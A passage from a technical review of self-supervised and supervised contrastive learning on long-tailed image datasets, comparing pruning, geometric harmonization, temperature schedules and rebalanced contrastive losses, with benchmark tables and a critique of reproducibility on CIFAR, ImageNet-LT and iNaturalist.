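With the full-label probe, SDCLR raised overall accuracy from 75.6% to 82.0% on long-tailed CIFAR-10 and from 47.1% to 55.5% on long-tailed CIFAR-100. Although SDCLR is meant to favour rare images, common classes gained 8.3 points on CIFAR-10 and rare ones only 4.9. The few-label results fit this aim better. On CIFAR-10, rare classes gained 8.6 points and common ones 0.5. On CIFAR-100, rare classes gained 4.6 points and common ones lost 1.0.

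Some of SDCLR's benefit may be unrelated to class size, since it also raised accuracy on the full, balanced CIFAR-100 from 62.8% to 66.3%. Replacing pruning with random dropout gave only 22.0% on the long-tailed set, so damaging the network is not enough by itself. Giving more weight to images with a high contrastive loss lowered accuracy from 47.3% to 46.5%. Jiang and colleagues found that this loss was only loosely related to class size, perhaps because it also depends on the random alterations made to each image.

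SDCLR's gains were smaller in later reruns. In *Combating Representation Learning Disparity with Geometric Harmonization*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2023) measured 50.7% accuracy for SimCLR and 52.9% for SDCLR on long-tailed CIFAR-100. Their SimCLR baseline was 3.6 points higher than that of Jiang and colleagues, which left less room for improvement. On ImageNet-LT, SDCLR scored slightly below SimCLR.

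Emphasising hard images is also risky. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Difficult Examples Hurt Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* that examples near the boundary between classes harm training without labels. A blurred truck that could pass for an automobile might be one such example. Pruning should help more when an image is hard because its features are rare than when it is hard because it is ambiguous.

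### How a rare feature grows

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*, try to explain mathematically why pruning works. Their model has features of different frequency but no classes. Each image consists of several patches, and each patch is

$$x = Mz + \xi$$

The columns of M are d orthogonal features, such as a wing, a wheel or a cargo bed. The vector z is mostly zeros and determines which features are present, and ξ is random noise that can be stronger than the signal. Feature j appears independently of the others with a probability proportional to ε_j, which is large for majority features and small for minority ones. The two images in a positive pair have the same features but different noise, and negatives are independent of the anchor.

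The network has one attention layer, which mixes information between patches, followed by m neurons. A neuron outputs zero unless its input passes a threshold. Liao and colleagues divide training into three stages.

In the first stage, all neurons grow in the directions of features. A feature recurs in both images of a positive pair and the noise does not, so each image that contains the feature strengthens it. At each update, a neuron's component along feature j is multiplied by at least about

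$$1-\eta\lambda+\varepsilon_j\,\frac{\eta\, C_z\log\log d}{d}$$

where η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and C_z is a constant. Growth compounds, so rarity costs a lot. If we ignore weight decay, then by the time a common feature's component has grown 100-fold, that of a feature one tenth as frequent has grown only 1.6-fold.

In the second stage, some neurons specialise. Liao and colleagues call a neuron lucky if its random starting weights align strongly with one feature and only weakly with all others. Lucky neurons come to represent that one feature, while the others learn mixtures of features. In the third stage, training converges, and a neuron's final strength along a feature it has learned is proportional to ε_j/ε_max, so rare features are learned weakly as well as late. This may be why Jiang and colleagues' probes needed so many labels to recognise rare classes.

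The theorem also guarantees each feature a number of specialised neurons of at least the order of

$$m\, d^{-(\varepsilon_{\max}/\varepsilon_{\min})^2}$$

This guarantee is too weak for the usual benchmarks. Ignoring constants, it requires 100 neurons to ensure one specialist for each of 100 equally frequent features. That rises to about 32,000 neurons if the most common feature is 1.5 times as frequent as the rarest, 100 million if it is twice as frequent, and 10²⁰⁰ if it is 10 times as frequent. Real networks presumably need far fewer neurons than this bound.

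The formula also gives the same number for common and rare features, so it doesn't prove that rare features have fewer specialist neurons. Simulations give better evidence for this. Across 100 runs per setting, more neurons aligned with the minority feature as it became more frequent. Liao and colleagues also list neurons from one trained network with five majority and four minority features. All seven lucky neurons on the list belong to majority features, and minority features appear only in neurons that mix several features.

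### The pruning theorem

Neurons that specialise in a rare feature are small in magnitude, so pruning by magnitude removes them first. The two copies of an image containing that feature then become less similar, which gives the image more influence on the next update. Liao and colleagues prove that pruning a fraction α of the neurons makes the rare feature grow by an extra amount of order α/d per update, compared with α/d² for other features. By the end of training, the rare feature's strength no longer depends on ε_min/ε_max.

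The proof assumes that pruning removes only neurons specialised in a single rare feature and that all other features are about equally strong. It also relies on features being independent. In real photographs, cargo beds appear with wheels, so giving more weight to images with cargo beds would also strengthen the wheel feature.

Liao and colleagues credit the pruning method to Jiang and colleagues and to a 2022 paper on graphs, but the version they analyse differs from SDCLR. It removes whole neurons, and so few that every removed neuron represents the rare feature, while SDCLR removes up to 90% of individual weights throughout a deep network. It also passes both copies of an image through the pruned network, whereas SDCLR's loss compares a full network with a pruned one. The theorem therefore gives a plausible reason why small weights should be linked to rare features, but it doesn't explain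 SDCLR's results.

It is also unclear how pruning could create more specialists, as the theorem states it does. In the appendix, whether a neuron counts as lucky depends on its starting weights, which pruning during training can't change.

The simulations varied how rare a feature was and did not test pruning. Liao and colleagues tested pruning on images, using a linear probe. The gap in the table is the difference in accuracy between the largest and smallest fifths of the classes.

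| Training set | Accuracy, no pruning | Accuracy, pruning | Gap, no pruning | Gap, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ρ = 1 | 90.9% | 91.5% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ρ = 10 | 79.3% | 84.9% | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ρ = 100 | 74.2% | 81.3% | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ρ = 10 | 51.2% | 56.3% | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ρ = 100 | 47.1% | 54.9% | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet-LT, ρ = 256 | 63.2% | 65.1% | 8.5 | 7.2 |

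On CIFAR-10 at ρ = 100, pruning raised accuracy by seven points but barely changed the gap between common and rare classes, so both must have gained about the same amount. The theorem predicts that pruning mainly benefits rare features, which fits the CIFAR-100 results better. The long-tailed sets are also much smaller than the balanced one, so pruning may work partly by reducing overfitting on small datasets.

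### Even spreading of images and of classes

Zhou and colleagues look for the cause in how the representations are arranged. A contrastive loss tends to spread images evenly over the sphere of unit-length vectors. If the classes are the same size, each gets an equal share of the sphere. In long-tailed CIFAR-10, an even spread would give airplanes 40% of the sphere and trucks 0.4%. Test images of trucks that land slightly outside their small region would fall among other classes. When Zhou and colleagues raised the imbalance ratio from 1 to 64 in a two-dimensional simulation, the large classes took up more and more of the space.

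They also state a lemma that the centres of the rare classes merge as the ratio goes to infinity, like the minority collapse that Fang and colleagues found for cross-entropy. This is weaker support because the lemma concerns a lower bound that equals the contrastive loss only when each class has shrunk to a point, which is the opposite of spreading images evenly. The derivation also replaces an average over negatives, in which common classes count more, with one in which all classes count equally, and this is valid only for balanced data.

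Their repair, geometric harmonization, aims to give each class the same room. Without labels, it has to estimate which images belong together:

1. Place K points on the sphere at equal distances from each other. The default is K = 100, whatever the number of classes.
2. For each image, apply a softmax to its similarities with the K points. The result is a soft guess at the image's group.
3. Use these guesses to estimate what share of the images each group has.
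4. Adjust the guesses until each group's total matches its estimated share. The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm does this by rescaling the rows and columns of the table of guesses in turn.
5. Add a loss that pulls each image towards its group's point, and keep the ordinary contrastive loss.

A group of 500 images and a group of 5 each get one point, so large groups contract and small ones get more room. The estimated shares matter because forcing groups to be equal in size would split a large class across several points. SwAV, an earlier clustering method that assumes equal groups, reached 52.2% on long-tailed CIFAR-100 at ρ = 100, while harmonization reached 54.0%.

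The groups only partly match the true classes. Their agreement was 0.50 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), up from 0.28 with SimCLR alone. Zhou and colleagues assume a perfect match in their theorem that harmonization leads to equally spaced classes. In the proof, they only look for a point where the slope of the loss is zero, which need not be a minimum.

On ImageNet-LT, harmonization raised SimCLR's accuracy from 36.7% to 38.3%, measured with a probe trained on 100 images per class. Rare classes gained 4.0 points and common ones lost 0.2, which is consistent with the theory. The advantage shrank when the researchers fine-tuned the encoders on the uneven labels with logit adjustment. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, accuracy was 46.6% without pre-training, 49.8% after SimCLR and 50.8% after SimCLR with harmonization.

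### Temperature schedules

The temperature τ affects how evenly images spread out. Suppose an anchor has 10 negatives at a cosine similarity of 0.9 and 1,000 at 0.1. At τ = 0.1, the 10 similar negatives supply 97% of the repulsion. Training then mostly separates each image from its closest neighbours, which spreads images evenly and preserves the details that distinguish them. At τ = 1, the 1,000 distant negatives supply 98% of it. Whole groups of images then move apart, and images within a group can stay close together.

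In *Temperature Schedules for Self-Supervised Contrastive Methods on Long-Tail Data*, Kukleva and colleagues argue that common classes benefit from grouping images with their neighbours, while rare classes such as truck benefit from separation because their images' neighbours mostly belong to other classes. To test this, they set the temperature τ by class size in long-tailed CIFAR-10. They used τ = 1, which favours grouping, for anchors from the five largest classes and τ = 0.1, which favours separation, for anchors from the five smallest. In the pair of similar classes they examined, the common class was as accurate as it had been at a fixed high temperature, and the rare class was more accurate than at any fixed temperature tested.

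Class sizes are unknown in unlabelled data, so their practical method varies τ for all images together, following a cosine wave:

$$\tau(t)=\tau_-+(\tau_+-\tau_-)\,\frac{1+\cos(2\pi t/T)}{2}$$

Here t is the epoch, and τ moves between τ₋ = 0.1 and τ₊ = 1 with a period T of 400 epochs. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, the schedule raised SimCLR's accuracy from 68.3% to 71.9%, measured with a probe trained on an equal number of images per class from the long-tailed set. Common classes gained 4.2 points and rare ones 3.1, so the schedule did not favour rare classes. On balanced CIFAR-10, it made almost no difference to MoCo's accuracy (90.2% and 90.0%).

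Kukleva and colleagues claim that a low temperature, which spreads images evenly, helps rare classes. This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues' claim that even spreading hurts them. Both agree that common classes should contract, but they treat rare images differently. Zhou and colleagues' harmonization gathers them around a shared point, while a low temperature keeps them apart. Gathering them helps only if the estimated groups are correct.

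### Telling the explanations apart

Zhou and colleagues tested all three repairs with the same encoder and probe. The table shows their results on long-tailed CIFAR-100 at ρ = 100 and, where available, on the full balanced set.

| Method | Common | Medium | Rare | All | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 55.0% | 49.4% | 47.7% | 50.7% | 66.8% |
| Temperature schedule | 55.5% | 50.3% | 50.1% | 52.0% | – |
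| SDCLR | 57.3% | 50.7% | 50.5% | 52.9% | 65.5% |
| Harmonization | 57.4% | 52.3% | 52.1% | 54.0% | 66.4% |
| Harmonization and schedule | 57.4% | 52.8% | 51.8% | 54.0% | – |
| Harmonization and SDCLR | 57.4% | 52.9% | 54.1% | 54.8% | 66.2% |

The temperature schedule adds 1.3 points to SimCLR but only 0.1 to harmonization, so the two probably correct mostly the same problem. SDCLR still adds 0.9 points to harmonization, and 1.9 on rare classes. That suggests a second problem, such as weakly learned features, that rearranging the classes does not fix. Harmonization also helped SimSiam (49.0% to 51.4%), which uses no negatives, so repulsion between images can't be the only cause.

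A sharper test would vary the frequency of a feature while keeping class sizes fixed. Liu and colleagues' dataset of half-images could be adapted for this. In their version, the right halves of common-class images often showed objects from the rare classes. A new version would keep the same class sizes but show only objects from common classes in the right halves. If rare classes do badly because they have few images and so little space, accuracy should be about the same on both versions. If they do badly because their features are rare, as in Liao and colleagues' model, accuracy should drop sharply on the new version, and harmonization should recover little of the loss.

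A useful control for the pruning experiments would train ordinary SimCLR with extra loss weight on images from rare classes, identified by their true labels. If SDCLR works by giving those images more weight, this should produce a similar gain. Running both methods on a balanced set of equal size, which has no rare classes, would show how much of the gain comes from regularisation.

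## Benchmark comparisons of rebalanced contrastive losses

Pruning, harmonization and temperature schedules rely on guesses about which images are rare. When labels are available, a loss can use the class sizes directly, and researchers have proposed many contrastive losses that do this since 2021. Many of them use the joint branch described earlier, with a logit-adjusted cross-entropy head making the predictions. Published accuracy has risen since then, but it is much less clear how much of the rise comes from the contrastive losses.

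### What each loss changes

In the earlier example, an automobile had about 57 positives in a batch of 256 images, while most trucks had only one, their own second copy. KCL, the loss that Kang, Li and colleagues designed after comparing feature spaces, uses the same number of positives, k, for every class. This changes less than it may seem because SupCon already divides by the number of positives, so a random sample of k positives pulls an anchor in the same direction, on average, as the full set.

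Two other methods give every class a reference point that doesn't depend on the batch. Targeted supervised contrastive learning (TSC, 2022) spaces one target per class evenly over the sphere and pulls images towards their class's target. The targets can't merge, so the method counteracts minority collapse among the training images. Parametric contrastive learning (PaCo, 2021) instead learns a centre for each class and compares each anchor with these centres as well as with other images. A later version, GPaCo, works without PaCo's second, slowly updated encoder.

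BCL averages the negatives within each class. Hou and colleagues' subclass-balancing loss (SBCL) instead groups the images of each common class by similarity into subclasses closer in size to the rare classes. It then pulls images of the same subclass together more strongly than other images of the same class. In long-tailed CIFAR-10 at ρ = 100, splitting the airplanes into subclasses of exactly 50 images, the size of the truck class, would produce 100 subclasses.

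ProCo, from *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, replaces the images in the batch with a model of each class. It uses the von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve on a sphere. Its density is C(κ)exp(κμ·x), where μ is the mean direction of the class, κ is larger for tighter classes, and C(κ) makes the density integrate to one. The loss needs the average of exp(z·x/τ) over all vectors x that the class could produce, where z is the anchor. Multiplying the two exponentials gives another function of the same form, so the average is

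$$\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(z\cdot x/\tau)\big]=\frac{C(\kappa)}{C(\|\kappa\mu+z/\tau\|)}$$

Every anchor can therefore be compared with every class, regardless of batch size. The weak point is that μ and κ are estimated from five images for the smallest classes of ImageNet-LT.

FBCL, as described earlier, gives the anchors of each class equal total weight. Two recent losses address other parts of the calculation.

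Ma, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Contrastive Loss for Long-Tailed Recognition*, found a conflict among SupCon's positives. Each positive appears in the numerator of its own term but only in the denominator of the others, where it acts as a negative. Adding up the terms, the anchor pulls positive p with a strength proportional to

$$\frac{1}{|P(i)|}-q_{ip}$$

where q_ip is that positive's share of the softmax. If the share exceeds 1/|P(i)|, the pull becomes a push. This happens in the earlier batch of two trucks and one automobile. The anchor has three positives, so the threshold is 0.33. Its own second copy has a share of 4.95/12.39 = 0.40 and gets pushed away, while the two copies of the other truck have shares of 0.22 and get pulled in. Once all the positives are equally close, each share is below the threshold and the push disappears. The conflict therefore affects the course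 of training more than the final optimum.

Ma and colleagues' loss stops positives from repelling each other and weights negatives by inverse class frequency. They designed it to benefit from training on more than two altered copies of each image. On ImageNet-LT, extra copies steadily improved a network trained with balanced softmax, which is logit adjustment inside the cross-entropy loss with λ = 1. With SupCon added, extra copies sometimes lowered accuracy. They report 61.1% accuracy on ImageNet-LT for their own loss. Because extra copies help even without a contrastive loss, a fair comparison would also train the rival methods on extra copies.

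Roh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium contrastive learning for imbalanced image classification*, changed the role of the class prototypes. BCL counts a prototype as one more image of its class. In a batch of 256 from long-tailed CIFAR-10, with two copies of each image, the airplane prototype is one of about 207 vectors and the truck prototype one of about three. Roh and colleagues instead give the prototype and the average image equal weight. With q_k for the prototype of class k and y for the anchor's class, their loss is

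$$\ell_i=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p}\log\frac{\exp\big((z_i\cdot z_p+z_i\cdot q_y)/2\tau\big)}{\sum_k\Big(\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{m\in k}\exp(z_i\cdot z_m/\tau)+\exp(z_i\cdot q_k/\tau)\Big)}$$

A second term pulls the classifier's weight vectors and the prototypes into the same arrangement, and a third is the usual logit-adjusted cross-entropy.

Their claim that minimising the contrastive term leads to a regular simplex doesn't follow. Suppose that all images of each class sit at the class's prototype and that τ is 1. The numerator is then e, every term in the denominator doubles, and the loss equals BCL's plus log 2. The loss also averages over all anchors, so common classes still count for more. The argument that rules out the simplex for BCL therefore applies here too.

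### Published scores

The first table shows accuracy on the two long-tailed CIFAR sets at ρ = 100. The first three rows are measurements from *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*. Ghimire (2026) reran BCL in *Where Does the Semantic Gain Come From?*. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) list the TSC, PaCo and ProCo scores for comparison in *BCE3S*. Where the table gives a training length, the network was a ResNet-32.

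| Method | Epochs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 200 | 71.3% | 37.3% |
| Balanced softmax | 200 | 75.7% | 40.7% |
| Balanced softmax, classifier retrained | 200 + 40 | 77.8% | 41.1% |
| TSC | – | 79.7% | 43.8% |
| PaCo | – | – | 52.0% |
| BCL, as published | 200 | 84.3% | 52.0% |
| BCL, rerun | 300 | 83.5% | 50.9% |
| ProCo | – | 85.9% | 52.8% |
| Equilibrium | 200 | 92.1% | 66.3% |

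The 90-epoch results on ImageNet-LT (ρ = 256) come from Jeong and colleagues, who retrained several earlier methods. "Rare" classes are those with fewer than about 20 training images.

| Method | Network | Epochs | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KCL | ResNet-50 | – | 30.9% | 51.5% |
| TSC | ResNet-50 | – | 30.4% | 52.4% |
| SBCL | – | – | 31.2% | 53.4% |
| PaCo, retrained | ResNet-50 | 90 | 26.7% | 48.9% |
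| BCL | ResNet-50 | 90 | 36.2% | 56.0% |
| FBCL | ResNet-50 | 90 | 37.5% | 56.6% |
| ProCo | ResNet-50 | 90 | 38.1% | 57.1% |
| ProCo with FBCL's anchor weights | ResNet-50 | 90 | 38.8% | 57.4% |
| Equilibrium | ResNeXt-50 | 180 | 40.1% | 58.8% |
| Balanced softmax | ResNet-50 | 200 | 38.2% | 51.0% |
| Balanced softmax, classifier retrained | ResNet-50 | 200 + 40 | 45.1% | 49.4% |

On CIFAR-100 at ρ = 100, the equilibrium loss is 14 points more accurate than BCL. At ρ = 10, Roh and colleagues report 71.0% for the equilibrium loss, about the same as the 70.9% that Cui and colleagues' 32-layer network reached with ordinary training on the full, balanced CIFAR-100. Moving from ρ = 10 to ρ = 100 lowers BCL's accuracy by 13 points but the equilibrium loss's by only 5. On ImageNet-LT, the equilibrium loss leads BCL by only 1.7 points and GPaCo by 0.8.

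Some of the CIFAR lead may come from how the methods were compared. Roh and colleagues took most of the competing methods' CIFAR scores from the original papers, and they ran PaCo on CIFAR-10 with settings meant for CIFAR-100. PaCo scored 77.2%, below the 82.3% that their own network reached with logit-adjusted cross-entropy alone. They also describe a split into 50,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images, but CIFAR has only 60,000 images, so the validation images must overlap with one of the other sets. If they are the test images, choosing settings on them makes the scores too optimistic.

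Their ablations are more informative because they change only parts of the loss. On CIFAR-10 at ρ = 100, adding the new contrastive term to the logit-adjusted loss raised accuracy from 82.3% to 88.6%, and then adding the alignment term raised it to 92.1%. On ImageNet-LT, a version of the method with BCL's contrastive loss scored 57.3%, 1.5 points lower than with the new contrastive term. The CIFAR-100 result needs an independent reproduction before it can count as evidence that the loss nearly removes the effect of imbalance.

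Step sets are almost absent from these comparisons. Jeong and colleagues, Roh and colleagues, Fan and colleagues, and Ghimire all used long-tailed CIFAR and ImageNet benchmarks, as did the work on the classifier-retraining baseline. Kini and colleagues reported step-set accuracy in 2023 for SupCon with and without a ReLU, but not for rebalanced losses. This leaves the theory's sharpest prediction untested, namely that at a temperature of 1, BCL merges the minority classes of a step set, while SupCon keeps them apart and FBCL spaces all classes evenly.

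### Four losses with the same training

To isolate the effect of the contrastive loss, Jeong and colleagues changed only the loss in the contrastive branch and kept the ResNet-50, the 90 training epochs, the image augmentations and the logit-adjusted branch fixed. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-LT, averaged over three runs, and mean accuracy after transfer to eleven other datasets.

| Contrastive loss | Common | Medium | Rare | All | Transfer, linear probe | Transfer, fine-tuned |
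|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 65.0% | 52.6% | 36.2% | 55.2% | 68.5% | 83.5% |
| SupCon | 65.8% | 53.3% | 36.1% | 55.8% | 68.6% | 83.5% |
| BCL | 65.8% | 53.7% | 36.2% | 56.0% | 68.7% | 83.8% |
| FBCL | 66.4% | 54.1% | 37.5% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 84.5% |

The four losses lie within 1.4 points of each other, even though SimCLR's loss makes no use of labels. For rare classes, neither labels in the contrastive loss nor BCL's balanced negatives made any difference. Only FBCL improved on them, by 1.3 points. (The step from SupCon to BCL changes two things, since BCL also adds class prototypes and SupCon ran without them.)

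FBCL's 0.6-point lead over BCL in overall accuracy is small but probably not due to chance, since each method's accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. Most of the lead comes from classes with at least 20 images. Only 136 of the 1,000 classes have fewer, so FBCL's 1.3-point gain on them adds less than 0.2 points to the average.

The comparisons do not include a network trained in the same way but without a contrastive loss. Jeong and colleagues list logit adjustment at 52.0%, but they did not mark that figure as retrained. The 3.2-point difference between it and SimCLR could therefore come from the contrastive branch, stronger image alterations or both.

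In the transfer results, too, the ranking depends on the evaluation method. With a linear probe, FBCL had the highest accuracy on only five of the eleven collections, and its average accuracy was 0.4 points higher than BCL's. After fine-tuning, the lead was 0.7 points. GPaCo did worse than all four losses with a linear probe (66.3%) but better than all except FBCL after fine-tuning (84.3%).

On long-tailed CIFAR-100, FBCL's advantage over BCL was 0.5 points at ρ = 100 and 0.3 at both ρ = 50 and ρ = 10. Jeong and colleagues also compared it with simpler ways of balancing BCL, over five runs each:

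| Training at ρ = 100 | Common | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCL | 66.0% | 33.8% | 51.7% |
| BCL with class-balanced sampling | 51.3% | 30.2% | 46.8% |
| BCL with inverse-frequency weights | 65.5% | 33.6% | 51.5% |
| FBCL | 66.5% | 35.1% | 52.1% |

At ρ = 200, inverse-frequency weights lowered BCL's accuracy from 47.6% to 46.4%, while FBCL raised it to 48.2%. This result is puzzling under the theory. The two losses would be identical if the whole training set formed one batch. In small batches, inverse-frequency weights still give every class the same total weight over an epoch, but FBCL gives rare classes less because it skips classes absent from a batch. At ρ = 100, a class with five images appears in about 11% of batches of 256, so its total weight under FBCL is roughly a ninth of the largest class's.

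FBCL therefore worked better, even though it is further from the theorem's conditions. This is probably because inverse-frequency weights multiply the loss on each image of the rarest class by about 22, which makes a few updates very large. FBCL's partial correction spreads the effect more evenly, so its benefit may come more from steadier updates than from the simplex that motivated it.

On CIFAR-100 at ρ = 100, neither BCL nor FBCL came close to the optimum that the theorem describes. The average cosine between class centres was 0.30 with BCL and 0.23 with FBCL, so FBCL separated the classes better, but in a regular simplex of a hundred classes the average would be −0.01.

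### Retraining the classifier as a control

A contrastive loss could raise accuracy on rare classes by improving the encoder, but the gain could also come from the classifier on top predicting rare classes more often. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline* (July 2026) measures the effect of retraining only the classifier. The first stage trains a network with balanced softmax for 200 epochs. The second stage freezes the encoder and trains the classifier for 40 more epochs on batches with eight images from each of up to 16 classes, with all classes drawn equally often. The paper compares the same first-stage network before and after retraining, using three random seeds.

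Accuracy on the rare classes rose for every seed in all eight combinations of dataset and imbalance ratio. At ρ = 100, it rose from 64.3% to 70.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 19.9% to 25.1% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-LT, it rose from 38.2% to 45.1% without any change to the encoder, a gain five times as large as FBCL's over BCL.

On ImageNet-LT, accuracy on common classes fell from 63.6% to 54.5%, and overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points. A likely reason is that the second stage corrects for class frequency twice, by drawing all classes equally often and by keeping the logit adjustment in its loss. By Bayes' rule, a classifier that fitted this loss perfectly would overrate trucks by a factor of 100 in the example with 5,000 automobiles and 50 trucks. Some of the gain on rare classes is therefore probably a shift of the decision boundary in their favour. On CIFAR-10, the shift helped and overall accuracy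 rose by 2.2 points, which suggests that the first-stage classifier still underrated rare classes.

FBCL looks different by this standard. Its gain on rare classes was much smaller, but common classes improved too, so the improvement can't come only from moving the boundary towards common classes. Rare-class accuracy alone would not show this difference. A retrained balanced-softmax classifier has higher rare-class accuracy than every contrastive loss in the ImageNet-LT table, but its overall accuracy is about seven points below BCL's.

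The experiment includes no contrastive losses, so it can't show how much of their advantage would remain after the same treatment. The obvious next step is to freeze the encoders from Jeong and colleagues' comparison and retrain all four classifiers the same way. If FBCL kept its lead on rare classes, the improvement would come from the representation.

### Reproducing a claimed gain

Ghimire (October 2026) examined semantic knowledge-driven contrastive learning (SKCL), a 2025 method that extends BCL with a graph of related classes. A language model describes each class, and the loss pulls an image towards the prototypes of its own class and of the classes with the most similar descriptions. What the network learns about seals should thus help it recognize otters. SKCL's published accuracy on CIFAR-100 at ρ = 100 is 54.0%, 2.0 points above BCL's.

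The code and class descriptions for SKCL are not public, so Ghimire wrote new ones and trained SKCL, BCL and ConCutMix in one framework, with three seeds for each. ConCutMix, another extension of BCL, adds training images made by pasting a patch of one photograph into another. After 300 epochs, BCL reached 50.9%, ConCutMix 51.7% and SKCL 50.3%. The standard error of the difference between SKCL and BCL is about one point, so the two are indistinguishable, but the result does not support a two-point gain from SKCL.

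Ghimire then added SKCL to ConCutMix's original code, and this time came within 0.3 points of the published number. However, most of the gain came from sources other than SKCL. The published scores put ConCutMix 1.15 points above BCL. Training ConCutMix for 300 epochs instead of 200 added 1.04 points, while adding the graph at 300 epochs added 0.23. The original comparison had used a 300-epoch result for SKCL and 200-epoch results for the other methods.

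Even 0.23 is an optimistic estimate, because Ghimire picked the best of seven variants after seeing their test accuracy. As a check, he had divided the test images into two halves and based decisions on only one. The graph raised accuracy by 0.73 points on that half and lowered it by 0.31 on the other.

The graph seems to add little because BCL learns most of it anyway. In a BCL network trained without the graph, 41% of the links matched the classes the network confused most often, compared with 2% expected by chance. Replacing the links with a random subset of the same size made no measurable difference. The result could be different on datasets with finer distinctions, where a language model might supply relations that are hard to learn from a few small photographs.

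### Recipes that change along with the loss

Most leaderboard comparisons have the same kind of problem. A new method usually uses its own image augmentations, training length and extra branches, while its paper reports rivals' scores taken from papers that used other training recipes.

The training recipe greatly affects scores, even with ordinary cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100 at ρ = 100, a ResNet-32 trained with cross-entropy scores 37.3% in the classifier-retraining paper and 51.5% in Fan and colleagues' ablation. This 14-point difference, with no contrastive loss in either network, is larger than the gap between cross-entropy and most of the specialised methods. Published CIFAR-100 scores for logit adjustment differ by almost seven points. Menon and colleagues originally measured 43.9% with the correction in the loss, while Fan and colleagues list it at 50.5%, which is 1.4 points below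 BCL. In their CIFAR-10 results, it is 0.2 points below BCL.

The first version of Ghimire's reproduction code gave scores four to five points too low for every method. Adding Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each image, recovered 2.1 points, and applying the patch-pasting step to half the batches instead of all of them recovered 2.9. Each correction was larger than the gain claimed for SKCL. Two runs with the same seed also differed by 0.6 points until he found that the seed didn't control the square's position.

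Training length can also change how methods rank. Jeong and colleagues' 90-epoch run of PaCo reached 48.9% on ImageNet-LT, whereas other papers list PaCo at 56.0% or 57.0%. A method that learns slowly may rank lower in a short comparison than in a long one, so training all methods for the same number of epochs makes the comparison fair only for that training length.

Contrastive training seems to help when methods are compared within a single training recipe. Fan and colleagues added a softmax-based contrastive loss to their strong cross-entropy baseline and raised accuracy from 51.5% to 53.9%. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points for common classes, 3.4 for medium ones and 1.9 for rare ones, so the gap between common and rare classes stayed at about 66 points. Replacing softmax with separate yes-or-no decisions for each class, in both the classifier and the contrastive loss, raised overall accuracy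 to 55.0% and rare-class accuracy by another 3.1 points. Their full method reached 59.5% when combined with other rebalancing techniques.

Many differences between methods are also close to the spread between runs. Ghimire estimates that three seeds can only resolve differences of about one point or more on CIFAR-100, and less reliably for rare classes. Jeong and colleagues' results on ImageNet-LT vary less between runs, but Roh and colleagues' main tables don't report the spread. Reporting the best epoch also biases results when there are no separate validation images, because it amounts to choosing the network on the test set. In Ghimire's 300-epoch runs of ConCutMix, the best epoch was 0.2 points above the average of the last ten.

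Repeated runs don't show how much the results depend on which classes are rare. With the usual label order, long-tailed CIFAR-100 at ρ = 100 always has 500 pictures of apples and 5 of worms, and 58 of men and 5 of women. A loss that does well with these pairs will score well in every paper that uses the set. Jeong and colleagues' comparison would be considerably stronger with the class order reversed in half the runs.

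## Evidence from naturally uneven image collections

Researchers who remove images from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet to create imbalance decide how many images each class keeps. In collections of wildlife photographs, medical scans and web pictures, class sizes depend on which images people happened to take, and rare classes can differ from common ones in many other ways. Contrastively trained classifiers fail on rare classes in some of these collections, but in the best-known one they recognise rare classes about as well as common ones.

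### How iNaturalist differs from thinned CIFAR

iNaturalist is a website where volunteers post photographs of plants and animals and identify the species together. Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2017), in *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset*, described the 2017 edition of the benchmark made from it, with 5,089 classes and ρ = 435. Most later work uses the 2018 edition, which has 8,142 species with between 2 and 1,000 training images each (ρ = 500). The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists 437,513 training images and 24,426 validation images, or three per species. FGVC5, the workshop that ran a competition on this edition, noted that many of the species look alike.

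Thinning CIFAR by random deletion guarantees label shift, meaning that only the class proportions differ between training and test, but there is no such guarantee for iNaturalist. For the 2017 edition, Van Horn and colleagues split each species' photographers, rather than its photographs, between training and test. This stops a network from scoring well by recognising a photographer's camera or usual location. But it also means that a species' training and test images can differ in more than their number, especially when few people photographed it.

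Researchers chose which classes to include in the iNaturalist datasets, although they didn't set the class sizes. The website's archive held about 54,000 classes, over 19,000 of them with a single observation. Van Horn and colleagues kept only classes that at least 20 people had photographed and whose identification the community had agreed on, so a rare species that volunteers can't tell from its relatives in a photograph is likely to be missing. The 2018 edition must have used a looser rule, since some of its species have only two training images, while the 2017 rule left at least eight per species.

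The number of images per species also varies with the kind of organism. In the 2017 edition, accuracy rose with the number of training images per species, but it varied widely among species with similar numbers. Birds averaged 222 training images per species and fungi 48, yet the best network recognised 67.3% of the birds and 74.0% of the fungi. It recognised 45.9% of the reptiles, which averaged 122 images per species. Across the 13 groups of organisms, the rank correlation between images per species and accuracy is about −0.3, so groups with more images per species were, if anything, harder to classify.

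### Rare species and rare ImageNet classes

Jeong and colleagues list results for the same methods on ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist 2018. In both datasets, "common" classes have more than 100 training images and "rare" classes have fewer than 20.

| Method | ImageNet-LT, common | ImageNet-LT, rare | iNaturalist, common | iNaturalist, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSC | 63.5% | 30.4% | 72.6% | 67.8% |
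| PaCo, retrained | 55.3% | 26.7% | 60.2% | 68.5% |
| BCL | 65.8% | 36.2% | 70.0% | 71.1% |
| FBCL | 66.4% | 37.5% | 70.4% | 71.9% |
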